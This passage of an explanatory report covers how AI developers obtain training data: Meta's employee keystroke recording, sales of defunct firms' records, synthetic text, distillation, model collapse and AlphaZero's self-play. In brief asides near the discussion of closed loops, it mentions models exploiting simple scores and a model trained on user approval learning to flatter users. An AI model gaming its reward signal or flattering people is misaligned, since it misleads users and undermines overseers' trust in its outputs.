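Meta tried something similar with its own employees. In April 2026 it began installing software on its American staff's computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, the company wanted to improve its models at tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. An internal memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work."

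In May, Reuters' *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course* reported that the software was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. The software also captured emails and messages that colleagues in other countries sent to American staff. A lawyer at the privacy group NOYB said that even this indirect collection could break European law, which requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data.

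Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared they were training their own replacements. Meta responded by letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It suspended the programme in June after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations, as Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed.

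Davidson's estimate of a few months depends on everyone cooperating, and Meta failed to get cooperation even from its own staff, on its own computers. Meta could have avoided some of the trouble by asking for volunteers, paying them and securing the data. The episode is not evidence for or against Reed's other prediction, that the first round of training would fail, because Meta hasn't explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained a model on them.

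Other companies have chosen simpler methods. OpenAI and the recruitment company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs, such as code and presentations, with the request that led to each one. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a report by Wired, says OpenAI provided a tool to help the contractors remove confidential details. At least part of the purpose was to test models. A file and its request show what a manager wanted and what a worker delivered, but leave out most of the steps in between. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX's AI model Grok will learn from employees' data, according to Realtid's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, a Swedish report on the trade in work records.

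### Which companies sell their records

Firms worry that sharing their data would help their competitors, and Davidson notes that AI companies' most successful sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data. Reed thinks organisations with data on real economic activity have far more power than they realise and should use it, as he says Ukraine is doing.

A market has emerged for companies' private records as AI training data. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on data for AI will reach $6.48 billion in 2027. Realtid puts the 2025 figure at less than $1 billion. Brokers offer between $100,000 and $2 million for a company's emails, documents and chat messages, sometimes with 48 hours to decide. Records of legal and accounting work are in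 particular demand. The broker Micro1 announced in October that it would spend $1 billion on company data over the next 12 months, according to the newsletter post *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*.

Several of the best-documented sellers are companies that have closed. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, arranged nearly 100 data sales in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 each. The largest known case is Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026 and left behind about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Google bid $10 million for its records in August, and Micro1 later offered $12.5 million. In October, more than 120 members of the US Congress urged Google and Spirit to protect former employees' privacy. Small (2026) writes in *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack* that Spirit had reportedly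 sold the data for around $10 million by November.

A company that has shut down has no competitors to worry about, so these sales don't show that successful firms will share their data. Micro1's chief executive says about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale, but he profits from the trade, and many of these businesses may never sell. Small companies rarely have enough data to qualify. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* asks whether AI should learn from a company that went out of business. For much of the work, the data is probably good, since an airline can lose money while its staff schedule crews and handle refunds well, but it would be less useful for learning strategy.

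The Spirit sale also shows that these purchases have little to do with the number of tokens. If an average email has 50 words and a chat message about 7 tokens, the whole archive contains roughly 10 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent of DeepSeek-V4's collection. At $10 million, that is a dollar per thousand tokens, and 100 trillion tokens at the same price would cost $100 billion. AI companies can afford such records as examples of particular kinds of work, or as material for simulated offices in which to train models, but not as a replacement for the web.

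If AI agents take over more office work, companies may get these records without watching employees type. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in a memo that he wanted agents to do most of the work while people direct and review it. He said the agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time. An agent's steps are easy to log, and each correction marks a mistake that a person noticed. Meta would still need permission to use the data, and it could collect corrections only on tasks that its agents already did well enough for people to assign to them.

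## What text written by models adds to training

Text written by a language model costs far less than any of these records. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite web pages into 486 billion tokens of training text. Each graphics processor produced about 33 million tokens an hour. If an hour on one processor costs $3, a dollar buys about 11 million tokens, compared with a thousand from the Spirit Airlines archive. At that price developers can afford as much synthetic text as they want, so its value depends on how much a model can learn from it beyond what it learned from the human-written originals.

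### How developers make synthetic text

The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a human-written document in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, while keeping the content. In another method, the model writes a textbook chapter from little more than a topic, so both the facts and the mistakes come from its earlier training.

In distillation, a student model trains on the output of another model, the teacher. That output may be text, but the teacher can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token. These give the student more to learn from than the single next token in human-written text. Developers can also have a model write many answers to a problem and train on those that a verifier accepts.

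Synthetic text can also fill in what people left out. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) used AI agents to work out the planning and tool use that might have produced existing software. This expanded the average project from about 4,900 tokens to 12,100. The added text supplies some of the steps that Reed says are missing from human writing, though they are a model's guess at how somebody could have built the program.

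Developers already rely on these methods. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SKT used its own models and stronger open ones to write new material for a training set of 8.2 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on synthetic text several times over while leaving out the medium-quality web pages in the same collection. The developers evidently expected the model to gain more from another pass over a rewritten page than from a first pass over an ordinary one.

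### Rewriting compared with repeating

*Kimi K2* describes how Moonshot tested rephrased training text on an early version of its model. Training for ten passes on the original wiki text gave 23.8 percent accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Ten passes on a single rephrased version gave 27.4 percent, and one pass on each of ten rephrased versions gave 28.9 percent. About 70 percent of the improvement came from rephrasing the text once, and the rest from using ten versions instead of one. The test covers only factual recall. Moonshot rephrased its other large collections at most twice, and it still regards scaling with synthetic data as an open question, partly because rewriting can introduce errors.

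In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) measured how much rewriting can increase the training value of a limited supply of text. They trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, roughly the shortage they expect for the next generation of leading models. Whenever a model stopped improving, they used RL to adjust the rewriter, rewarding it for clear writing, faithfulness to the source, and text the model could still learn from. The adjusted rewriter then rewrote the same documents again. By their measure, this made the documents 3.4 to 5.2 times as useful for training as simply repeating them did.

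If the same factor applied to the effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, which already includes a gain from repetition, the stock would be equivalent to between 1,400 and 2,100 trillion tokens. That would be enough for the 1,300 trillion that a leading training run might need in 2030. The larger stock would delay the shortage by 17 to 23 months if training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. But this is a long extrapolation, because the experiment used at most 4 billion human tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's collection is about 8,000 times larger.

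The rewriter also started as a general language model that had learned from far more text than the experiment allowed. Yu and Xiong rewarded faithfulness partly to keep this extra knowledge out of the rewritten text. Yet at the two larger sizes, their models did better than models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh human text. Rewritten text may be easier to learn from, but some of the rewriter's extra knowledge may also have ended up in it. A leading developer that had used all the public text couldn't count on gaining knowledge this way, because its rewriter would have learned from the same pages as the model in training.

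### Mixtures and wholly synthetic text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested how much synthetic text to use by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite some unfiltered web pages, either as polished prose or as questions and answers, and write textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. They then measured each trained model's loss on a varied set of human-written texts.

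Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web pages, and training only on textbook chapters was notably worse. But with large training sets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web pages alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent. For textbook chapters, it was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale.

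Using unfiltered pages probably exaggerates the benefit of synthetic text, since rewriting a page also cleans it up. Leading developers filter their pages, so they already have part of this gain. Larger models could also be trained on less synthetic text before their performance suffered, which is a discouraging sign for replacing most human writing.

Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and scored them on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Training on the best human-written web collection they tried gave a score of 13.77. The table shows the scores for web pages rewritten in four formats, first alone and then mixed in equal parts with well-filtered web pages.

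| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Training on synthetic text alone matched training on a mixture of synthetic text and web pages only when the synthetic text took the form of mathematical problems, where the gap was smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs. With the other formats, adding web pages raised scores by between 1.1 and 2 points, mostly on tests of common sense and everyday language.

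The best mixtures in this study were 60 to 80 percent synthetic, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues found best, probably because the two groups measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on human writing, which favours training text that resembles human writing. Niklaus and colleagues used tests made of questions, which favour text that contains questions, and they warn against mistaking a match in format for better data.

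Their most encouraging result for the supply of text came from rewriting low-quality web pages. When they replaced half of a well-filtered training set with these rewrites, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Developers filter out most of the web, so rewriting could recover some of that text.

More capable rewriters didn't reliably produce better training text. In the main experiment, a rewriter with 27 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 1 billion. Kang and colleagues found that increasing a rewriter's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters helped, but increasing it to 70 billion didn't help further. Variety in the rewritten text seems to matter more. Qwen 3 included both a problem and a solution in every output that the researchers examined closely, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same heading. SmolLM2 finished only 68 percent of its solutions, yet it produced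 better training data than Qwen 3. These results weaken the case for a loop in which each model writes better data for its successor, at least when writing data means rephrasing.

### Learning from a teacher

Distillation might seem to require a teacher that is better than the student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this by training 24 teachers of various sizes on various amounts of text. They used each one to help train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The student minimised

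$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the words people wrote, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses.

A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text, improved the student's test accuracy by 1.5 percent. Even a teacher less than half the student's size, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved it by 1.3 percent, although it made the student slightly worse at predicting text. These gains are small because they are relative to the student's accuracy without a teacher, which was about 40 percent. A 1.5 percent gain is therefore about 0.6 of a percentage point.

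The teacher that improved the student's test accuracy most was the same size as the student but had trained on 300 billion tokens. It raised accuracy by 4.3 percent, while a teacher nearly five times larger, trained on the same amount of text, raised it by only 2.8 percent. With the best teacher, the student reached roughly 42 percent accuracy, below the teacher's 43 percent.

Weak teachers helped only when the student kept learning mainly from human text. The teacher of equal strength had trained on a different random sample of web pages than the student, so some of what it passed on may have come from pages the student had not trained on. A developer that had already trained on all the available pages would not get that benefit.

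### Whether processing can add information

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that synthetic text can add anything. Let $W$ be whatever the human text is about, $D$ the text itself, and $Y$ the synthetic text that a model makes from it. The data-processing inequality holds that if $Y$ depends on $W$ only through $D$, then

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;D)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. To prove the inequality, add up what $D$ and $Y$ together reveal about $W$ in two different orders:

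$$I(W;D) + I(W;Y\mid D) = I(W;Y) + I(W;D\mid Y)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $Y$ adds no information about $W$ once $D$ is known. The last term can't be negative, so $I(W;Y)$ can't exceed $I(W;D)$. It can easily be smaller. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewriting web documents as encyclopedia articles cut their average length from 1,243 tokens to 708, which probably removed some information along with the padding.

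Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) use the inequality in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* to argue that an intelligence explosion is not near. If a model trains only to reproduce its own output, nothing in the process distinguishes an improvement from any other change. They don't think this rules out self-improvement, but they conclude that a system needs some independent way to find out that it is wrong, such as an experiment or a proof checker.

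The inequality limits the information a text contains, but a model absorbs only part of that information, so the gains from rephrasing don't contradict it. The inequality also ignores the computation needed to derive one thing from another. An observer with unlimited computing power could derive a theorem from the axioms without seeing the proof, but a mathematician who knows the axioms can learn a great deal from the proof. Similarly, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them down adds no information in this sense, but it saves the reader some work. For a product of two large enough primes, that work would be far beyond any existing computer.

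*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by counting only the information that a limited class of predictors can extract. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but almost none that an ordinary reader can use, so decrypting it increases the usable amount. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that usable information equals total information if the predictors have unlimited computing power.

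Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the patterns that a limited learner can find from everything that looks random to it. Among programs $P$ that run within a time limit, they look for the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify what the program fails to predict about the data $X$. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of how much structure there is to learn.

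They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models found the pattern almost immediately. Under another, they made no progress because the result looked random. Under a third, they kept improving as training continued, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally simple and take the same computation to run. Computation can therefore produce patterns worth learning, but a developer who spends more on computation may get only noise. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the patterns are useful for any particular task.

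### Surpassing the teacher

Self-improvement requires a model to become better than the one that wrote its training text, whereas stretching the supply of human data does not. A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would have only the teacher's abilities. To surpass the teacher, it needs something that the teacher's ordinary output lacks.

The missing ingredient can be a check. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the inequality to a model $M_t$ that helps train its successor $M_{t+1}$ with the help of an outside signal $S$, such as a software test:

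$$I(W;M_{t+1}) \le I(W;M_t) + I(W;S\mid M_t)$$

Without the signal, the last term disappears, and the model's information about the task can only stay the same or fall, however many rounds of training follow. The signal makes it possible for the next model to improve. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100. In 200 attempts, it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and training on the correct answer can teach the next model to find it more often. At that success rate, each check provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so the method takes a lot of computing power.

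Li and colleagues count proof checkers among these outside signals. But a proof checker applies rules of logic that a model has probably already learned from textbooks, so it may add very little information in the strict sense. Finzi and colleagues' explanation fits mathematics better, because the search turns rules the model already had into results it couldn't have reached in one attempt. A laboratory experiment does add information, since its result may not follow from anything in the text.

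A student may also learn skills that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues borrow Ilya Sutskever's example of a model predicting the murderer's name near the end of a detective story. The model has to work out who did it from the clues, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards. The researchers found a simple version of this in an experiment where a program generated sequences of symbols using partly hidden probabilities. The trained model learned to infer the missing probabilities from each sequence, which the program never had to do. This weakens the argument that a system trained to imitate people can't surpass them, although solving a puzzle that someone designed is far from doing original research.

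The data-processing inequality applies fully to facts that nobody has recorded and no calculation could reveal, such as how Reed's customers will respond to a new product.

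## Model collapse: when training on model output makes models worse

A model trained on another model's output never copies that model perfectly. If its own output is then used to train a third model, whose output is used to train a fourth, each model inherits earlier errors and adds some of its own. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. A single round of training on synthetic data often helps, but a system that kept improving itself might train on its own output for many rounds.

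### Copying a bell curve

The effect doesn't depend on language. Suppose a researcher fits a normal curve (a bell shape) to the heights of 100 people, draws 100 new heights at random from that curve, fits another curve to only the new heights, and repeats. Each curve is a very simple generative model.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. It estimates the variance, a measure of spread, as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so for $n$ samples the estimate is a little low on average:

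$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{\sigma}^2\bigr] = \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)\sigma^2$$

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent a round. It falls to 37 percent of the original after 100 rounds and to 0.7 percent after 500. The mean also wanders, because each sample's mean differs from the mean of the curve it came from. The curve becomes a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from where it started. The model no longer produces both tall and short people, and even its average height is probably wrong.

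Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the low estimate of the variance, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays level only because a few runs in which the variance grows enormously offset the many in which it shrinks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models, since training many sequences and averaging them is impractical.

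Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 heights per round, the curve's expected variance would still be 95 percent of its original value after 500 rounds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied a similar model in *Position*, with a fixed list of possible outcomes, and found that the expected time until only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the sample size. Taken literally, this means developers using all public text could train trillions of successive models before noticing the start of total collapse.

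Rare facts disappear much sooner. Suppose a fact appears once in a training set, and every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. The fact has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next training set and an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds, however large the training sets are. A fact that appears 100 times would almost certainly survive all ten rounds. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less.

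### The experiment with Wikipedia articles

Besides chance, Shumailov and colleagues list two other causes of model collapse: models too simple to represent the data, and training procedures that fit it imperfectly. All three can affect language models. To test language models, the researchers used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had pre-trained.

The researchers trained a language model further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it read 64-token passages from those articles and write the next 64 tokens of each, and they trained the next model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the experiment five times. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

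Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But even these models predicted real articles better than OPT-125m did before it trained on any of them. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, and performance got only slightly worse.

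The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search compares several continuations and keeps the most probable, so it would remove unusual text even if every model were perfect. Penalising repeated phrases made the collapse worse still, because the models then used less suitable words to avoid repetition.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

A developer would be unlikely to throw away all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared doing so with keeping everything. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier stories or was added to them.

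With replacement, the loss on real stories rose from generation to generation at every model size, while with accumulation it stayed the same or fell slightly. To check whether the larger size of the accumulated training sets explained the difference, the researchers tried replacing the old stories with an equally large synthetic collection. The models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whether or not humans wrote it.

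A simpler case shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each generation fits a linear rule to noisy examples, then uses the rule to label new examples for the next generation. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ the number of input variables and $T$ the number of examples per round, the expected errors after $n$ rounds are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

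With replacement, every round adds as much error as the first. With accumulation, the examples from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the training set at that point, and because the error is squared, they add $1/i^2$ as much. After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by 1.55. Accumulation never multiplies the error by more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, argue that the same limit applies well beyond linear rules.

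Accumulation has drawbacks, though. By round 50, the training set is 50 times its original size, so a developer with fixed hardware might have to train on a sample of it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the loss also seems to level off in that case, but nobody had proved that it must. Accumulation also worked less well for images of faces, where the error kept rising slowly and later faces lost details such as glasses.

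A bigger difficulty for self-improvement is that keeping old data can bound the error in a training loop, but something else has to make the models better. In the linear case, the best model is still the one trained only on real examples.

### Harm from a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. They also studied linear rules, but assumed that the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and that this mismatch stays the same however much data there is. The error on real examples is then

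$$E_{\text{test}} \approx B + V + \zeta, \qquad \zeta \approx p^2 M$$

$B$ and $V$ are the ordinary errors from fitting a rule to limited, noisy data, and they can shrink towards zero as data grows. $M$ is the size of the mismatch, and $p$ is the synthetic share of the training set. The term $\zeta$ doesn't shrink, so if the developer keeps doubling the real and synthetic data together, the model eventually stops improving.

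The paper gives 1 percent as an example of a harmful share of synthetic data, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same result with 0.1 percent. Under the theorem, any fixed share leaves some permanent error, so there is no threshold. But the error grows with the square of the share. At 1 percent, it is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with purely synthetic data, and at 30 percent it is 9 percent of that. The paper also counts any data that differs from the test data as synthetic. By that definition, ordinary web pages are synthetic for a model whose developers test it on legal contracts.

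The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues' synthetic examples improve with more data, while Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch fixed. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' setup, a larger first training set gives a more accurate first rule, which labels later examples more accurately. Rewritten web pages probably fall between these two cases, since a better rewriter makes fewer factual mistakes but may keep the same habits of style.

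If the mismatch is the problem, a developer can try to remove it by discarding bad examples. Dohmatob and colleagues mention work by Feng and others on selecting synthetic data, but say that nobody had rigorously studied how well this works. Even an imperfect verifier could help a lot. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 91 percent are correct. A new model that learned to match them would start the next round at 91 percent, and if the verifier's mistakes were random, another round would bring it to 98 percent. But if the verifier always accepted the same wrong answers, the second round would add nothing.

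### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, sometimes several in one paper. For example, one image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Its developers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it wasn't collapse because the error had stopped rising.

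The table lists the definitions beside the forecasts that Schaeffer and colleagues make for large models trained on a growing web.

| What counts as collapse | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Error rises at all, compared with real data alone | None given |
| Variety shrinks to nothing | Virtually no present threat, though partial loss is a real problem |
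| Extra data improves models at a different rate | May happen |
| Whole categories of real data vanish or blur together | Some loss, of unknown size and speed |
| Rare cases vanish | Some loss, of unknown size and speed |
| Models produce things that real data never would | None given |

Schaeffer is also a lead author of the paper that found accumulation safe, so this isn't a neutral review. The forecasts depend on developers keeping old data, improving their filters and using more data each time. These are reasonable assumptions about the web, and leading companies already have copies of pages from before AI writing was common. The assumptions may not hold for an AI system that mostly generates its own training data.

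### Zenil's argument about closed loops

Hector Zenil and his co-authors apply the theory directly to such a system. They first published their argument in January 2026 and have since revised it. Let $P$ be the distribution of real data, $Q_t$ the distribution that the model of generation $t$ produces, and $\alpha_t$ the share of the next training set that comes from outside. The next model learns to imitate the mixture

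$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

If a model could match this mixture exactly, each round would multiply the remaining difference from real data by $1-\alpha_t$. If the outside share stayed at 10 percent, 1 percent of the original difference would remain after 44 rounds. With no outside data, the difference would not shrink.

Real models also add errors in every round because they train on finite samples. Outside data limits how far these errors accumulate. If each round shifts a model's average output by a random error of the same typical size, training on 10 percent outside data limits the total drift to about 2.3 times that size. Without outside data, the drift reaches about 22 times that size after 500 rounds and keeps growing. Rare outputs also disappear, as they do from the bell curve. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a system that becomes more autonomous by relying ever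 more on its own output will degenerate instead of becoming more intelligent.

In their revision, they weaken one part of this claim by accepting that an outside share that shrinks toward zero can sometimes be enough. If the share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the starting difference remains after 99 rounds. If it falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference never goes away. These calculations leave out new errors. If every round adds new errors of the same size, a share that shrinks toward zero can't keep them from building up.

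The argument therefore holds only if the outside signal fades quickly compared with the errors that each round adds, each new model is trained only to imitate its data, and no independent test determines which outputs go into that data. Zenil and colleagues say their theorems don't cover systems with fixed rules or an external evaluator, and that a machine can work without people while still learning from instruments and experiments.

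### Loops with checkers, experiments and users

The assumption that no independent test screens the model's output doesn't hold when a proof checker is used. The checker's rules don't change when the model does, so it rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is. But it doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. If the model also chose its own problems, it could drift towards easy or trivial ones while every proof remained correct. Developers would need another source of problems, such as open questions in mathematics or programs that somebody wants to verify.

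Experiments, including experiments on AI itself, also supply an outside signal. When a model proposes a new training method, the result of trying it depends on how the trained network performs, not on what the model expected. A company that trains its next research model on such results isn't running a closed loop, even if no person takes part. It still has to choose tests that represent the abilities it wants, or training will improve the wrong ones.

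Zenil and colleagues are more pessimistic about work outside formal settings. They argue that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended tasks, that a trained model used as a judge will also collapse, and that models will exploit simple scores. The last point is Goodhart's law, which Reed also relies on. But their theorem applies only if the outside signal fades, and an imperfect signal can persist. A thermometer with random errors still measures the real temperature, and averaging repeated readings cancels the errors out. Constant bias is more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove it, so a signal with the same bias each time would pull every generation of models towards the same wrong answer.

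Users provide this kind of mixed signal, because they bring questions the model didn't write and notice when its code fails. Shumailov and colleagues expected data about people's genuine interactions with AI systems to become more valuable for this reason. A model that learned only from users' approval might learn to flatter them, but the theorem describes a different failure, in which the model loses contact with the world.

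Speed could still make a loop more closed. Suppose a system started with equal amounts of outside evidence and generated text, then doubled the generated text every round while outside evidence arrived at a constant rate. The outside share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, and about 21 percent of the starting difference would never go away. A very fast software explosion could produce this pattern, because generated text would grow with the number of AI workers while laboratory results and customer feedback arrived at their usual pace. Developers could counteract it by giving outside evidence more weight in training, although repeating a small amount of evidence eventually stops helping. For AI research itself, they could also run more small experiments, as far as their computing power allowed.

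### Losing variety without losing accuracy

A verifier does much less to protect variety than accuracy. Suppose a model has two equally good ways to prove a kind of theorem and trains each round on 100 of its own correct proofs. The verifier accepts both methods, so chance alone decides how often each one appears. The model's accuracy would stay at 100 percent, but by the standard calculation for random drift, one method would disappear after about 140 rounds on average. A method that appears in only one of the 100 proofs has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the next round.

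This happens faster when problems differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts at easy problems and 1 percent of its attempts at hard ones, equal numbers of attempts produce 90 solutions to easy problems for every solution to a hard one. Training on everything the checker accepts would give the model very little practice at the problems it most needs to learn. Developers can correct this by making more attempts at hard problems or keeping fewer solutions to easy ones, but they have to measure variety separately from correctness.

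Using several different models may help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) followed Shumailov and colleagues' method with a single model, then also studied repeated training across several. It reports that diversity among the models reduces the narrowing of ideas. Zenil and colleagues accept that a group may lose variety more slowly than one model, but argue that it will still converge on its members' shared errors if nothing new comes in. Models from rival companies may share many errors because they learned from much of the same web.

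Whether a model collapses also depends on which models it learns from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In its theory, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that wrote the data learned only from stable sources. A model can also collapse despite having a reliable source if an unstable one feeds into its training, directly or through other models. A company could apply this by training each new model on the output of a few well-tested models instead of on whatever its predecessor produced.

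Other countermeasures require more computing power. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites research on models that handle several kinds of data, which found that using more computation to generate each synthetic example reduced collapse.

A loss of variety may harm research more than most other work, because new approaches usually begin as unusual ideas. Lambert expects copies of similar AI researchers to propose similar experiments, and repeated training on their own most successful work could make them even more alike. Keeping the original human text would preserve the unusual ideas in it, but not those that AI systems came up with later. To preserve those, a company would have to keep the systems' failed and neglected proposals and occasionally use computing power to retest them.

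## AlphaZero: superhuman play without human games, and where the method carries over

Two DeepMind programs learned only from games they played against themselves and kept improving instead of collapsing. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started with random moves in the board game Go. Three days later it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The two programs are the clearest evidence that a system can far surpass people without human examples, but board games have features that most work lacks.

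### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) writes as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. Given a position $s$, the network outputs a probability for every possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ that predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It plays out 1,600 short simulations, each of which follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. At every step along the way, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

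$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions the move has led to, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $k$ controls how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network computes move probabilities and a value for it, and the search uses the value to update the averages.

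The program is more likely to play a move the more often the search returns to it. Suppose a position has two legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the positions after the second move turn out to be better by 0.2. With $k = 1$, about 89 percent of the 1,600 simulations will go to the second move, so the search reverses the network's ranking.

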